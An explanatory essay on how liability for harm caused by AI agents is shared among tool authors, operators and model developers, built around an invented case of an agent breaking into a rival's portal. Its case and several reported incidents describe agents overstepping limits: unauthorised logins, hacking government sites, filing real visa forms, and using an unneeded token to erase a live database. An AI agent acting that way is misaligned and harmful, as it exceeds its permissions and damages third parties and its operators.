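# Who Is Responsible When a Tool Author, an Operator and a Model Developer Together Enable Harm

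## How a tool, an instruction and a model combine to cause harm

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools. Tools are software that lets the agent act on the world, such as a web browser, a payment interface or a scanner that looks for weaknesses in a network. Different people may supply these parts. The model developer trains the model and decides what it will and will not do. The tool author writes and releases the tool. The operator, a person or business that many statutes call the "deployer", sets up the agent and gives it instructions. When an agent harms someone, each of the three may have made a contribution that was necessary for the harm but not sufficient alone. Lawyers have met similar problems with defective products, exports with both civilian and military uses, and unlawful material on internet platforms. Writers on AI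 borrow from all of these areas, and they disagree about who should be responsible for what.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a volunteer writes a program that tests logins. It takes the address of a login page and a list of usernames and passwords, tries them in turn and records which ones work. Such a program is called dual-use because administrators use it to find weak passwords on their own systems and intruders use it on other people's. The volunteer puts it online for free as an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

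A retailer downloads the program to check its own staff accounts, runs it on its own machines and connects it to its agent. An employee later tells the agent to get the prices that a rival charges its customers, which are behind a login in the rival's customer portal. The model uses the program to find a working password, enters the portal without permission and copies the prices. The rival loses 900,000 euros through lost business and the cost of dealing with the break-in. The break-in causes no physical injury or damage.

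The loss required all three contributions. Without the tool, the model could not have accessed the portal, and without the instruction, it would not have tried. The developer contributed a model whose training had made it likely to comply with a harmful instruction instead of refusing. Real cases seldom depend so clearly on each contribution, because another tool or model might have worked just as well.

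### One tool call, step by step

The sequence starts when the model receives a description of the tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the operator's software requests a list of tools from the MCP server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs, all written by the tool author. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a programming guide from the developer of the Claude models, explains that the model receives the specification and later the result, but never the code. The volunteer could have prevented the harm at this stage by keeping the program private, or by building it to test only sites whose owners had agreed. The retailer could have denied this agent access to the tool. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* advises operators to allow only specific tools and to review the list periodically, because even a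 trusted server can add new ones without notice.

The operator writes the instruction. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the choice of a goal, which belongs to the human user alone, from the choice of means, which the user leaves to the agent. The retailer's employee asked for prices without saying how to get them. Adding "from public sources only" would have been easy, but it is harder to say whether the employee should have seen the need for those words.

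The model then produces a request that names the tool and fills in its inputs, here the address of the portal and the passwords to try. The request results from the developer's training, the tool's description and the instruction given to the model, and no human wrote it. A model can also decline, and Anthropic's interface lists "refusal" among the reasons a model's turn may end. But the developer settled during training how the model would tend to respond, before the developer could know anything about this retailer or its plans. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also screen requests as they come in.

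Nothing has reached the rival's portal yet. Anthropic says that "the model never runs anything on its own," and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the same arrangement, in which the customer's application usually executes the call, though AWS can do so itself. In the invented case, the retailer's software executes it. The tools specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call. The general overview of the Model Context Protocol goes further and requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, though it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. Many operators will prefer to skip the approval step. Google Cloud distinguishes agents that wait for approval from agents that act without it, and warns that approval helps little when users trust the agent too much and accept its suggestions without checking them.

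The specification also requires an MCP server to check its inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A tool author who hosts the server can therefore refuse a caller. But the retailer runs its own copy, so the volunteer cannot do this. The volunteer could only have built limits into the code before release, and the retailer could have removed them.

Finally, the retailer's software adds the tool's result to the conversation, and the model continues. Anthropic describes this as a loop that runs as long as the model keeps requesting tools. The break-in is therefore a series of calls that try passwords, log in and then retrieve the prices page by page. At each call, the model could have refused and the retailer's software could have stopped the process. If the retailer followed the specification's advice to log tool use, it also has a record of every call.

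Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, examines a similar exchange and asks who was free to refuse at each step. The model's provider need not answer a prompt, and the agent need not act on the answer. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner has the "ultimate responsibility". Freedom to refuse is a sensible test, but a party can be free to refuse a call without knowing it is taking place. Burgess also relies on the terms and conditions under which users accept tools at their own risk. Those terms may settle matters between the retailer and its suppliers, but the rival never agreed to them.

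### Fault, cause and shares of the loss

The rival wants its money back, and its claim falls mainly under tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm. The details differ by country, but a few ideas recur.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under American law, as outlined in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The rival might argue that the retailer left a break-in tool within reach of an unsupervised agent, that the developer tested its model too little, or that the volunteer released the program without safeguards. All three arguments face an obstacle because the rival's loss is purely economic. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses, which include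 lost revenue, than for injury to people or property.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In its most familiar form, products liability, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it less safe than the law requires. It is present in every copy, whereas a manufacturing fault may affect only a few. A model's willingness is also present in every copy, so if it is a defect at all, it is presumably one of design. But the law may not treat a model as a product. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, thinks strict product liability will rarely apply to AI outside physical goods. It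 is also hard to apply a rule about commercial sellers to the volunteer, who sold nothing. The type of loss is again a problem, because the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes this branch of law as covering injury to a "person or property".

Either way the rival must prove causation, which has two parts. For factual cause a court normally applies the "but-for" test: would the loss have happened but for what the defendant did? Legal cause, which American lawyers call proximate cause, is a matter of policy. The court decides whether the link between conduct and loss is direct enough, and typically holds defendants only to harm they could reasonably have anticipated. The volunteer, the retailer and the developer all satisfy the but-for test, because the case is set up that way. The test therefore cannot choose between them, and the dispute moves on to legal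 cause and fault. (English law also has a fallback, "material contribution", for harm that several wrongdoers cause together although none of them passes the but-for test alone.)

Suppose a court finds all three liable and assigns each a 300,000-euro share of the harm. Kornhauser and Revesz set out the two main rules in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, so the rival may collect all 900,000 euros from any one of them, but no more than that in total. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

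The choice of rule matters most when one party cannot pay, because the rule determines who bears that party's share. If the volunteer has no money, several liability leaves the rival with 600,000 euros and an uncompensated loss of 300,000. Under joint and several liability, the rival can instead recover the full 900,000 from, say, the developer. The developer can then seek contribution (EU texts call it "recourse"), which is the right of a party that paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. It gets 300,000 from the retailer and nothing from the volunteer, so it bears 600,000, its own share plus the volunteer's.

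The solicitors Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report an example from the Taskforce's statement in which a hospital trust buys a diagnostic AI tool and a defect in it harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient, but it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's view that contract will generally be the primary basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. That helps the retailer and the developer, who presumably have a contract with each other, more than it helps the rival.

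### Blame, compensation, guilt and regulatory duty

Whether a party owes money and whether it deserves blame are separate questions, and the answers are most likely to differ for a volunteer tool author. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers a tool that stays unchanged while someone upgrades the model behind it. The combination can then do things outside the tool's original scope. People who judge by outcomes will put some of the blame on the tool author, while people who judge by what the author could have foreseen at the time may put none there.

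An employer may have to compensate people harmed by an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable in this way for its AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable. The rival therefore has to show that a human being or a company was at fault, or rely on a rule that does not require fault.

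Criminal guilt usually requires more than tort liability. According to the University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a tort claimant wins damages by showing that the defendant caused the loss. To convict someone of unauthorised access, a prosecutor will normally also have to prove a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. If the employee wanted the prices and never imagined a break-in, perhaps no one is guilty of a crime, although the retailer may still owe the rival money.

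Regulatory duties, by contrast, can apply before anybody suffers harm. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act divides these duties among the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems and the deployers. It has no separate category for someone who writes a tool and gives it away. Dividing the duties is difficult because model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular setting, yet some risks are easier to reduce in the model than in every product that relies on it. For practices that the Act prohibits, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine does not compensate the rival.

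### The problem of many hands

The moral side of the difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) named it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected two common solutions, one based on hierarchy and the other on collective responsibility. Neither would help much with the login tool, because the volunteer, the retailer and the developer have no common superior and are hardly a group, since they may never have heard of one another.

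Thompson proposed judging people individually by causal and volitional criteria. Roughly, a person is responsible if what they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. All three parties meet the causal criterion and nobody forced them to act, but each can claim some ignorance. The volunteer did not know who would download the program, the developer did not know what tools its model would find, and the retailer did not expect the model to treat a locked portal as an obstacle to get around. Reed and colleagues find the same pattern in AI supply chains generally: developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, users know the use but perhaps not the weaknesses, and no one has all the information. Outsiders know even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, points out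 that it is hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice while companies keep much of their risk management private.

Somebody can still be responsible for the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call the conclusion that nobody is responsible for a joint action "too quick" and attribute it mainly to the method of analysis. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have known better. The retailer could have looked at a list to see which tools its agent had. The developer could not have known about this particular program, but it could have known that login testers exist and that somebody would connect one to its model.

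### When one party has two roles

One party sometimes holds more than one of the three roles. In almost 45% of the incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the developer and the deployer were the same organisation. Those incidents involve many kinds of AI, so the figure for agents may be quite different, but the overlap occurs with agents too. For example, OpenAI's own agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an episode that Farrar (2026) mentions in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

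Operators often write their own tools. Anthropic reports that the "vast majority" of tool use on its platform involves tools that the customer defined. Anthropic also writes tools, and it runs the code for some of them, such as web search. For tools that control a browser or run shell commands, Anthropic publishes the specification and the customer's software carries out the actions. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact specifications. A developer in that position has supplied part of the tool and much of the model's skill in using it, as well as the model's tendency to comply.

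It is hard to tell from incident records how often harm involves three separate parties. Allmendinger and colleagues compiled 9,001 incidents and linked each one to the organisations that provided or deployed the AI system, but not to suppliers of components such as general-purpose models. Under that method, the data would include the retailer but probably not the volunteer or the developer.

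## The view that the operator should answer

The retailer made the choices that led to this particular loss. It connected a login tester to an agent, let the agent reach other companies' websites and did not require anyone to approve the agent's calls, and its employee set the goal. The volunteer and the developer, by contrast, each made one product for everybody. The retailer also stood to gain from the prices, and the rival can probably trace the login attempts to the retailer, because they came from its machines.

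Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives a more ordinary example. A sales team lets an agent edit the customer database and tells it to merge any duplicates. The agent mistakes two customers for one and deletes one customer's history. Hennis assigns the developer a share of the responsibility if the merging logic was faulty. But the team granted access without a review step and gave an untested instruction, and the developer took no part in either decision.

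Another argument for holding operators responsible concerns incentives. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, imagines a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and uses it anyway. Holding only the developer accountable would make little sense, because liability can deter the doctor from using the tool carelessly. Placing all the liability on developers might also discourage them from releasing imperfect but useful tools. Herbosch still thinks developers are generally in the best position to reduce the risks, so the argument supports giving operators some of the responsibility, but not necessarily all of it.

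### The FTC and the White House

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the most prominent official to take this view. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he refused to treat agents as having wills of their own and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He added that in many cases where companies said their agents had broken loose, the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions.

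It is less clear whether the person holding the hammer is the developer or the operator. OpenAI had both developed the model and run the agent, so Ferguson did not have to choose between them. Hennis notes that these were conference remarks, not a rule, and that Reuters took them to be aimed at developers who instruct agents. The FTC's investigations fit that reading. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the agency has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

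The FTC's treatment of Rytr is a better guide to cases where the supplier and the user are separate. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC imposed an order on the company. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He objected to penalising a developer merely because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the order aside. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it did so because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr created deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that users would break the law. The FTC also observed that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq, *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*).

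The volunteer could say the same about the login tester. But by its own reasoning, the FTC could still act against a supplier that did know, and the agency's position has changed with its leadership. In January 2024, under Lina Khan, the FTC spoke of looking "upstream" for whoever was "driving or enabling the lawbreaking", citing illegal robocalls, for which it had pursued internet phone providers as well as telemarketers.

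In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. The framework is not binding, as WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposed protection to the statutory defences available to American gun manufacturers. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, against developers and users.

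Such a shield would remove one possible defendant without making the operator liable. It also might not apply to the login case. If the retailer's employee never intended a break-in and broke no law, the developer may have trouble identifying unlawful conduct by a third party. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes a grey area between a developer's design duties and its liability for other people's acts.

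By October 2026 the administration had shifted its emphasis towards developers' liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks favoured holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which they thought would work better than new rules. A White House task force also told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. This position does not strictly contradict the March framework, since a developer could be liable for its model's failures but not for its customers' crimes. But a harm like the rival's may be partly a failure of the model and partly the customer's fault. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether users "share legal responsibility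 for what they instruct those models to do".

### Agency, negligence and statutory duties

Agency law governs when a person or company (the principal) is responsible for what someone else (the agent) does on its behalf. Although an AI system is not a legal person, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask whether the business that deployed the system authorised what it did. Authority can be express, as when a user gives a command or switches on a permission. It can also be implied by the nature of the task or by the user's habit of letting the system do similar things.

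Nobody expressly told the retailer's agent to break in. The rival could argue that the retailer implicitly told it to by giving it a password tester and asking for prices behind a login. The retailer would reply that it had installed the tester to check its own staff accounts. The rival may get more help from a doctrine called ratification, under which a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be responsible as if it had authorised the act in advance. The retailer would therefore be in a much worse position if a manager learned how the agent had obtained the prices and used them anyway.

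A negligence claim does not depend on authority. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how carefully a business chose its AI vendor, tested the agent before deployment, monitored it and responded to incidents. The retailer could have limited the tester to its own web addresses, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to. The firm also expects the standard of care to rise, so running an agent with little oversight, which may be reasonable today, may be negligent in a few years. The rival would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely economic loss.

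The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on operators. Hennis explains that Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not collecting a competitor's prices.

American hacking law fits the facts more closely. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet, an AI agent from Perplexity that logged into people's Amazon accounts to shop for them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court thought Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, because Comet had the account holders' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to the appeals court. The rival never gave permission either, so the ruling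 appears to help it. But Amazon sued Perplexity, which supplied the agent, not the shoppers who gave it instructions.

Intent is another obstacle. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified in the Senate that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. To violate the Act, a person must "intentionally access" a computer, and the retailer can say that no person intended this access.

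### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could travel first and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of its website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Frankfurt Kurnit recounts that the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument and held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, and Air Canada said it would comply.

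An operator in Air Canada's position therefore cannot pass responsibility to the software itself, and California's AB 316 now rules out a similar defence there. But the chatbot's supplier was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no need to decide how a supplier and an operator should divide a loss. The customer had also relied on what the airline's chatbot said. The rival had no dealings with the retailer's agent and relied on nothing. (The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.)

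*Mobley v. Workday* weighs against this view. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none of them hired him. Mobley, who is Black, over forty and has a disability, sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed Workday a task they would traditionally have done themselves, deciding which applicants to reject. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

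Agency law usually makes the principal answer for its agent, but here it exposed the supplier to a direct claim. This is partly because American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. No equivalent definition would make the developer responsible for a break-in. The court's reasoning is still a problem for the view that the operator alone should answer, since the retailer also delegated the decision about how to get the prices, which its staff would once have made themselves.

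### Developers' usage policies

Developers state in writing that operators are responsible. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, says that operators must accept the company's usage policies and that by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Those policies forbid breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks the company's rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. Both documents let operators adjust the model's default behaviour within limits. A business that accepts this control and promises to use it properly also seems to accept some responsibility for the consequences.

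That is a good argument for the developer to use against the retailer, but not against the rival, who never agreed to the policies. Frankfurt Kurnit makes the same point about consumers and regulators. The firm adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a party that designed the agent or controlled it in practice.

The rival could still use the policies as evidence. A retailer that accepted a ban on unauthorised access can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility, and neither can the developer that wrote the ban. If a developer publishes a list of things its model should refuse to do, an operator has some reason to expect those refusals and take fewer precautions.

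### The promise-theory argument

Burgess also concludes that the operator should answer, but argues from promise theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Burgess first used the theory to model software that configures computers. It starts from the rule that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. From this Burgess derives the "Downstream Principle", under which the receiver, not the sender, controls whether an offer has any effect, just as a thrown ball is caught only if someone chooses to catch it.

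In an AI agent, the model recommends a tool call to the operator's software. Because the software is downstream of the model, it is responsible for accepting the recommendation and activating the tool, "no matter how inappropriate" the model's response. Burgess treats the software as a stand-in for the intentions of the people behind it, so its owner is responsible. By this argument, the retailer is responsible for every password its agent tried, even though the model proposed each attempt.

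This matches how tool calls work, since the retailer's software did carry them out. But the retailer had set up the software to run whatever the model sent, with no step for deciding whether to accept each request. Whether that was blameworthy depends on what the retailer should have expected the model to send, which is the ordinary question in negligence.

The principle also has no obvious stopping point. The rival's portal, which accepted the password, was even further downstream, so taken literally, the argument would make the rival responsible for the break-in to its own system. Few people would accept that. Burgess adds that providers remain responsible for serious bugs, that negligence on either side can shift the balance of blame, and that in a complicated system a compromise among several parties is more likely than a single culprit. With those qualifications, the argument points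 less clearly to the operator.

### Hidden risks and harmless instructions

An operator may have no practical way to discover the risk. The retailer cannot tell by inspecting a model that it would break into a portal, and tests will only cover situations that somebody has thought of. Tools can be just as hard to inspect, particularly when they run on the tool author's server. Herbosch proposes that users' accountability should grow with their ability to make informed decisions about deployment. For something as complex as a self-driving car, Herbosch thinks it illogical to shift responsibility away from the developer and doubts that warnings can fully convey the risks.

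By that standard, the retailer is more responsible for the tool than for the model. It knew what a login tester does and had its own copy of the program, but it knew much less about how the model would behave when it reached a locked page. A defender of the operator view can answer that the retailer did not need to understand the model to restrict it. Limiting the tester to the retailer's own addresses would have prevented this loss whatever the model tried to do. That answer is weaker for tools such as web browsers, which are useful because they can reach almost any site.

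A harmless instruction can also lead to a harmful plan. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

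Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a more damaging episode at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting. With that token it erased the volume holding the live database.

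These incidents do not fit well with Ferguson's remark that agents turn out to have done as instructed, because nobody asked for visa applications or a deleted database. One could coherently argue that whoever sets an agent a goal accepts the risk of whatever means it finds. But operators would then be liable for deciding to run an agent at all, however careful their instructions, which is in effect strict liability. That is a much stronger claim than that a person who swings a hammer should answer for the damage.

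A better argument for the operator view concerns permissions. Anthropic ran its test with access to the live internet, and PocketOS's agent could read a token it did not need. In both cases the operator gave the agent more access than the task required, and could have discovered this without knowing how the model works internally.

### The retailer's position

If only the operator is responsible, the retailer owes the rival all 900,000 euros, and the volunteer and the developer owe nothing. On the facts as given, the retailer is also the easiest of the three to fault, because it left a password tester connected to an unmonitored agent that had no legitimate reason to use it on other people's websites.

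Suppose instead that the retailer had limited the tester to its own addresses, told the agent to use public sources only, and had someone check the logs every day, but the model got around the limit and took the prices within an hour. If operators are liable only for negligence, the rival probably recovers nothing. If they are strictly liable, a careful retailer pays 900,000 euros for a fault in a model it could neither inspect nor retrain. And if the retailer is insolvent, the rival bears the loss under either rule, even if the developer could easily pay.

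## The view that the model developer should answer

Even a careful retailer's agent may break into a portal. The retailer cannot retrain the model, but the developer can. The developer's training sets how readily the model does this, and every copy ships with the same tendency. If the developer trains the next version to stop at a locked page, every customer's agent will tend to stop there. Otherwise each customer has to build its own safeguard, and some will build a bad one or none.

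Operators have some influence over what a model is willing to do, because they can add instructions and some developers let customers train a model further. But how well a model follows an instruction also depends on the developer's training, and a retailer that trains a model on its own catalogue is unlikely to test how the model behaves at login pages afterwards.

Developers also know the most about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) as a template for state legislatures. The bill starts from the finding that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who can do little to test the model.

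US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bases his argument on incentives. He told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would secure safety better than making AI's creators liable for "what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that the existing law Bessent relies on is enough. He warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Much depends on whether courts will treat a model's willingness to do such things as a product defect.

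### Refusal as a safer design

American courts often decide whether a design is defective by comparing it with a safer one that the maker could have used. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would write this test into federal law for AI. The claimant would have to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

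The rival can probably show that the risk was foreseeable, even if the developer had never heard of the volunteer's program. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI firms had disclosed several cases in which their own models hacked government websites and outside companies. A developer that releases a model after those disclosures can hardly argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

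The rival then needs an alternative design. The model could start the task but, on reaching the locked page, decline to guess passwords and report back. It could also ask for confirmation before trying to log in to any site the operator has not listed as its own. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts consider both kinds of safeguard, which it lists as "refusal behaviors" and "per-action or per-output approval". A model that refused the employee's whole request would be a poor alternative, because there is nothing wrong with asking for a competitor's prices.

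Developers already build such features, so they are feasible, but they do not always work. OpenAI designed Operator, an experimental agent, to ask its user before taking significant actions such as making purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator spent someone's money without authorisation after a safeguard failed. Under the institute's bill, a control that exists in theory but is impractical to use would not by itself prevent a model from being considered defective.

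The burden a safeguard would place on legitimate users is harder to assess. A model that refused every password test would be useless to administrators, including the retailer's own. The call that breaks into the rival's portal differs from a legitimate one only in its address. Any model that tries to tell them apart will sometimes refuse an administrator who is testing a company's second website. A confirmation step is less disruptive because the administrator can answer yes, but it may stall an agent running overnight with nobody there to reply. The rival's best argument is therefore for a narrow safeguard that applies only to password attempts on unlisted sites. Security consultants test other companies' systems for a living, but they could list the client's site in advance.

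Finally, the rival must show that the safer design would have prevented the loss. A refusal very likely would have, because an employee who never imagined a break-in would not have looked for another way in, but a confirmation request might not have if the employee habitually approved everything. The developer could also argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did, so its training did not legally cause the loss. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) rejects the general claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. That seems right here, since the developer could have foreseen break-ins as a type of harm without foreseeing this one.

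All of this requires evidence held by the developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to establish liability properly when harm occurs. The AI LEAD Act would help by letting a court infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes do not fully explain this one. The institute's bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

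### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and AI as a product

Product liability law applies only to products, and courts have disagreed about whether software is one. In *Rodgers v. Christie*, a murdered man's mother sued the foundation behind an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial, because the man accused of the killing had been free under that system. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's statute, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it provided information and guidance rather than a physical object.

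By contrast, in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as an example of courts beginning to treat AI systems as products.

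The judge allowed Garcia to bring product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction seems to favour the rival, because trying passwords on a portal is an action and hardly an expression of ideas.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the language model underneath the app. This part of the ruling is the most relevant to the login case, where the developer supplies a model and the retailer builds it into an agent. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that turns out to be defective. Garcia alleged that Google had done the latter. The developer in the login case played no part in setting up the retailer's agent,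 so the rival would have to argue that the model's willingness made the model itself defective.

In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether its design caused the death. The early ruling means only that the claims could succeed if true. Garcia's case also concerned a death, whereas the rival's loss is purely economic.

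UIC Law Library also points out that AI systems can change after release, so they may have no fixed design to judge. This is a serious problem for software that keeps learning from its users, but less so for most language models, because the developer normally freezes a version before release and can say which version the retailer's agent used.

### Negligence and strict liability

Supporters of developer liability disagree about whether a developer should pay when it has been careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a core dispute. Suppose the developer tested its model thoroughly and trained it to stop at locked pages, but the model broke into the portal anyway. In negligence, the rival would recover nothing from the developer. Under strict product liability, the rival would still have to prove a defect. Under the broader form of strict liability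 that American courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, the rival would not have to prove a defect.

Several drafts in Congress follow the negligence approach. A discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A later Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI firms with a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

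Weil argued for the broader form in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A negligence court asks whether the developer skipped a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still expose the public to serious danger. The court is also unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built or released the model at all. Weil would therefore treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues similarly about systems with unpredictable capabilities, and says strict liability would simply make developers "pay for the harm they cause and the risks they generate".

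Ordinary damages do not deter the worst outcomes, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe and a large enough one might leave no court to order payment. Weil would therefore award extra, punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. He would also require developers to carry insurance. A court that followed this approach might order the developer in the login case to pay more than 900,000 euros, if the evidence showed that a model that would break into a portal might also have broken into a power station. The amount would depend heavily on how the court estimated the risk of a harm that never happened.

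The Future of Life Institute published a narrower version in July 2026, alongside its product liability bill. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over any twelve months. The ARCH Act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It exempts deployers, end users and "tooling providers", so neither the retailer nor the volunteer would be liable under it.

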